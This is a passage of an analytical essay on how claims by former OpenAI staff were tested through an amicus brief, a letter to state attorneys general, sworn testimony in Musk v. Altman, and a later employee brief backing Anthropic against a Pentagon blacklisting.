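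Markov couldn't know directly whether Altman had read the equity documents he signed, and so whether he had lied. It is even harder to establish that Altman never meant to honor the charter. A court might have been more willing to hear Markov's attack on Altman's honesty than the theory about the charter, because federal evidence rules let people who know a witness give an opinion on whether that witness is truthful. The rules are much stricter about guesses at what someone secretly intended.

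The evidence about Markov's motives is mixed. He told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. But by then he had joined Anthropic, and OpenAI mentioned in its response that some of the twelve worked there. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman.

Neither clue is strong evidence. Suppose Markov held $1 million of OpenAI shares and a victory for Musk would have cut their value by 20%, or $200,000. A brief from twelve outsiders might have raised Musk's chance of winning by one percentage point, so filing it would have cost Markov about $2,000 on average. Any gain to Anthropic's staff from the brief was just as remote. The risk of perjury is a better reason to believe Markov's account of events, but it gives little support to the conclusions he drew from them.

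### Why the judge refused the brief

On 1 May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the former employees leave to file their amicus brief, in a short footnote to Gonzalez Rogers (2025), *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and didn't help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

Gonzalez Rogers was not saying that she disbelieved the former employees. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim. She was already assuming that OpenAI's founders had promised to keep it a nonprofit, as Musk alleged, so a dozen people who remembered similar promises could add nothing.

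Timing also mattered. Encode filed while the judge was deciding whether to block the restructuring until trial, a decision in which judges consider the public interest. In March 2025 she denied Musk's request, ruling that he had not shown he was likely to win, but offered him an early trial, according to Fortune (2025). The former employees filed their brief five weeks later, after she had decided that question.

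In the same order, she let Musk's main claims go ahead, including his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. She also ruled that his emails with the founders did not form an express contract. What the former employees knew could still matter at trial, but one of the parties would have to call them as witnesses.

### The letter to the attorneys general

Twelve days after the brief, on 23 April 2025, more than 30 people published a letter to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Nine were former OpenAI employees, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). Five of the nine had also joined the brief, so the two documents together represent 16 former employees.

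Attorneys general were a more promising audience. The public is the beneficiary of a charity like OpenAI, but members of the public generally can't sue on the charity's behalf, and Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Musk couldn't either. Bonta could have let Musk sue in the state's name but refused that April, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta and Jennings could investigate the restructuring, demand documents, and go to court if they disliked the terms.

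*An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) makes a legal argument that needs few inside facts. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signers argued that building AGI is not in itself the mission, so a plan that helps OpenAI build it faster doesn't necessarily serve the charity. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, demand more information from the company, and make sure the nonprofit stayed in control.

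OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen the nonprofit, and again said that some of "these former employees" worked at Anthropic. The group behind the letter answered that none of its former OpenAI signers did. The company had apparently repeated a remark that applied only to the brief.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had made the decision after talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders. OpenAI (2026) described the plan it disclosed in September 2025 as "substantially different" from the one Musk had first challenged. The company completed the restructuring that October, after Jennings said she didn't object and Bonta signed an agreement with it.

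| What the letter asked for | What the attorneys general obtained |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the restructuring | It went ahead in a changed form |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, though it owns only about a quarter of the shares |
| Protect the mission from investors | On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission |
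| Keep public oversight | A nonprofit committee can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must give notice of major changes in governance |

The weak point is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed. Jennings required only that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of the safety committee, be off the company's board within a year. A director who has voted for a release on the company's board may be reluctant to halt it on the nonprofit's.

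It is unclear how much the former employees contributed. Jennings had been watching the plan since 2024, and a coalition of California nonprofits and labor groups had also asked Bonta to halt it. OpenAI changed course twelve days after the letter appeared, too soon for the letter to have been the main cause. The coalition had concentrated on a fair price for the charity's assets, and the former employees could add a reason for the attorneys general to insist on control of the company as well.

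### What former staff and directors said at the trial

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. OpenAI's former leaders gave the most damaging evidence about Altman. Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, who had voted to fire him, said in a video deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra).

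TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists some of McCauley's examples: Altman had not told the board that the company was about to launch ChatGPT, and he had misrepresented to another director McCauley's view of whether Helen Toner should leave the board. The second accusation is unusually easy to check, because McCauley knew her own view and the other director knew what Altman had said.

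Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped both sides. Musk's lawyers used his criticism of Altman, but he also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026). Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which might explain their criticism of Altman. But a competitor had no obvious reason to help OpenAI by criticizing Musk.

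A deposition in October 2025 had already weakened some of Sutskever's evidence before the trial. In 2023 he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. At the deposition, he acknowledged that most of the memo's supporting screenshots came from Murati and that he hadn't checked some of what she told him with the people involved. A director who received separate warnings from Sutskever and Murati might have counted them as two independent sources, even though much of Sutskever's warning came from Murati.

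Rosie Campbell, listed as Rosemary among the twelve, testified in person on 7 May. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after it disbanded the team where she studied the risks of AGI. She said the company had changed from a research organization where people often talked about safety into one focused on products.

She also backed Toner's account of Microsoft's unapproved use of GPT-4 in India, but added that the model wasn't a huge risk and that she was worried about the precedent. Toner had not told senators this. The incident supports a complaint about OpenAI's procedures but not the idea that the company endangered anyone in India.

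OpenAI's lawyers got three concessions from her on cross-examination.

- She agreed that building AGI probably takes a great deal of money, which supports OpenAI's reason for having a for-profit arm. She also said that the computing power behind commercial products was not necessarily needed for the mission. The two answers fit together if the mission is to make AGI beneficial, whoever builds it, as the letter to the attorneys general had argued.
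- She said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This damages Musk's image as the defender of safe AI, but has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke a promise.
- She had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, according to an article on the site SarkariForms. So had nearly all the staff, which makes it weak evidence that she trusted him.

None of the three contradicted Campbell's account of events at OpenAI. They made her evidence more useful to jurors, who now knew that she was not a Musk partisan and that she accepted part of the company's case.

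Musk's side also paid an expert, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had received between $300,000 and $375,000. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who skips a required safety review. But he had no knowledge of whether Altman had done so and was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove it, so that part of his opinion was only as strong as the evidence from people who had been inside the company.

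Altman had to answer the insiders in person when Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked him whether he was completely trustworthy and confronted him with what Murati and McCauley had said, according to Tech Brew. In 2024, by contrast, he could answer for the exit agreements with a short post.

Some of the most revealing evidence came from Brockman, who had never dissented. OpenAI was forced to hand over his private journal during the court process. In a 2017 entry, he worried that saying they were committed to the nonprofit would prove to be a lie if they changed its structure a few months later. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken his entries out of context. No departing employee could have supplied the journal, and Brockman had not written it for an audience.

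### The verdict

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Plaintiffs have a set number of years to sue, usually counted from when they knew or should have known about the wrong. In 2025, OpenAI argued that Musk had missed the three-year limit on his fraud claim because the three years began in 2019, when Altman told him about the first for-profit entity. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she couldn't yet tell whether they had. By the trial, only two main claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that the jury found Musk had filed both too late.

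So the court never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission. Jurors could have reached the same verdict whether they believed all of the testimony from Campbell, McCauley and Murati or none of it. Altman can fairly say that he won, but not that a jury cleared him of what the three described. A legislator who thought before the trial that there was a 30% chance Altman had misled the board should not lower that estimate because of the verdict, and the testimony might be a reason to raise it.

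### Supporting a rival against the government

In early March 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department's staff and contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company sued, calling the label retaliation.

On 9 March, employees of OpenAI and Google submitted an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, counted more than 30, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Two weeks later, Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, put the number at nearly 50. All wrote in a personal capacity.

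They argued that if the department disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have canceled the contract and hired another company, and that punishing Anthropic instead would discourage people in the field from openly discussing AI's risks. They also wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting".

This brief suited its purpose better than the one the former OpenAI employees had offered Gonzalez Rogers. Anthropic was asking for an immediate order against the label, so the label's effect on the industry was relevant, and the employees could describe it from experience. They didn't claim to know what had happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction later that month, but nearly everyone else who filed a brief had also criticized the Pentagon, so the ruling doesn't show that the employees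 persuaded her.

Signing the brief was probably much safer for these employees than criticizing their own labs. Altman had also publicly opposed the label, so OpenAI's staff weren't contradicting him on the main point, and junior people at Google could see that one of its most senior scientists had signed. The risk came mainly from the government, which was a customer of their employers and had just shown that it would punish a lab that defied it. By comparison, Alex Turner objected to Google's own Pentagon contract, and he resigned that June.

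The signers were also arguing against their employers' short-term commercial interest. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department days earlier and stood to win work that Anthropic lost. Microsoft (2026) cited that agreement in a separate brief for Anthropic. The signers' statement about lethal targeting applied to OpenAI's and Google's models as much as to Anthropic's, so it is closer to a statement against interest than most open letters are. But every lab would be safer if the government couldn't blacklist a supplier over a disagreement, and staff who own shares in a lab would benefit from that.

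A judge or legislator should read the brief as a professional opinion, useful for assessing what current AI can do reliably. It doesn't help resolve disputes over what a lab did, and its signers' support for a competitor in one case is weak evidence that they would speak up if their own employer skipped a test.

### Which setting tested the claims best

Sworn questioning tested insiders' claims best. OpenAI's lawyers had the company's records, months to prepare and a strong reason to find mistakes, yet Campbell's account of events largely held up. Molo's questioning showed that Sutskever had relied on Murati, even though the memo helped Musk's case.

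In the earlier example, a legislator's belief that a lab had skipped a test rose from 30% to 68% after a tester accused the lab. Suppose the lab's lawyers then cross-examine the tester and, again using invented rates, seriously damage the account 50% of the time if it is false and 10% of the time if it is true. If the account survives, belief rises to 79%. If they damage it, belief falls back to 30%. Surviving cross-examination makes the accusation more credible because a false account is more likely to be damaged. The twelve employees' brief was never tested this way.

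Trials have their own drawbacks. Lawyers choose the witnesses and ask only what helps their side. A jury in a dispute over a charity had no reason to assess Campbell's views on the risks of AGI, and no lawyer could have cross-examined her about events that haven't happened. The trial came 21 months after Musk sued, and the court did not rule on the insiders' claims. Few lab employees could count on a plaintiff as rich as Musk to bring a case in which their evidence mattered.

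The attorneys general were faster and changed how OpenAI is run. They could demand records without waiting for a lawsuit. But they worked largely in private, so outsiders can't tell which of the former employees' claims they checked or what they found.

Legislators can use the testimony from *Musk v. Altman* in their own hearings, because it is sworn and the company's lawyers have already had the chance to challenge it. A committee investigating OpenAI in 2027 could start by reading the transcripts, then question Murati, McCauley and Altman about the points the jury never had to decide.
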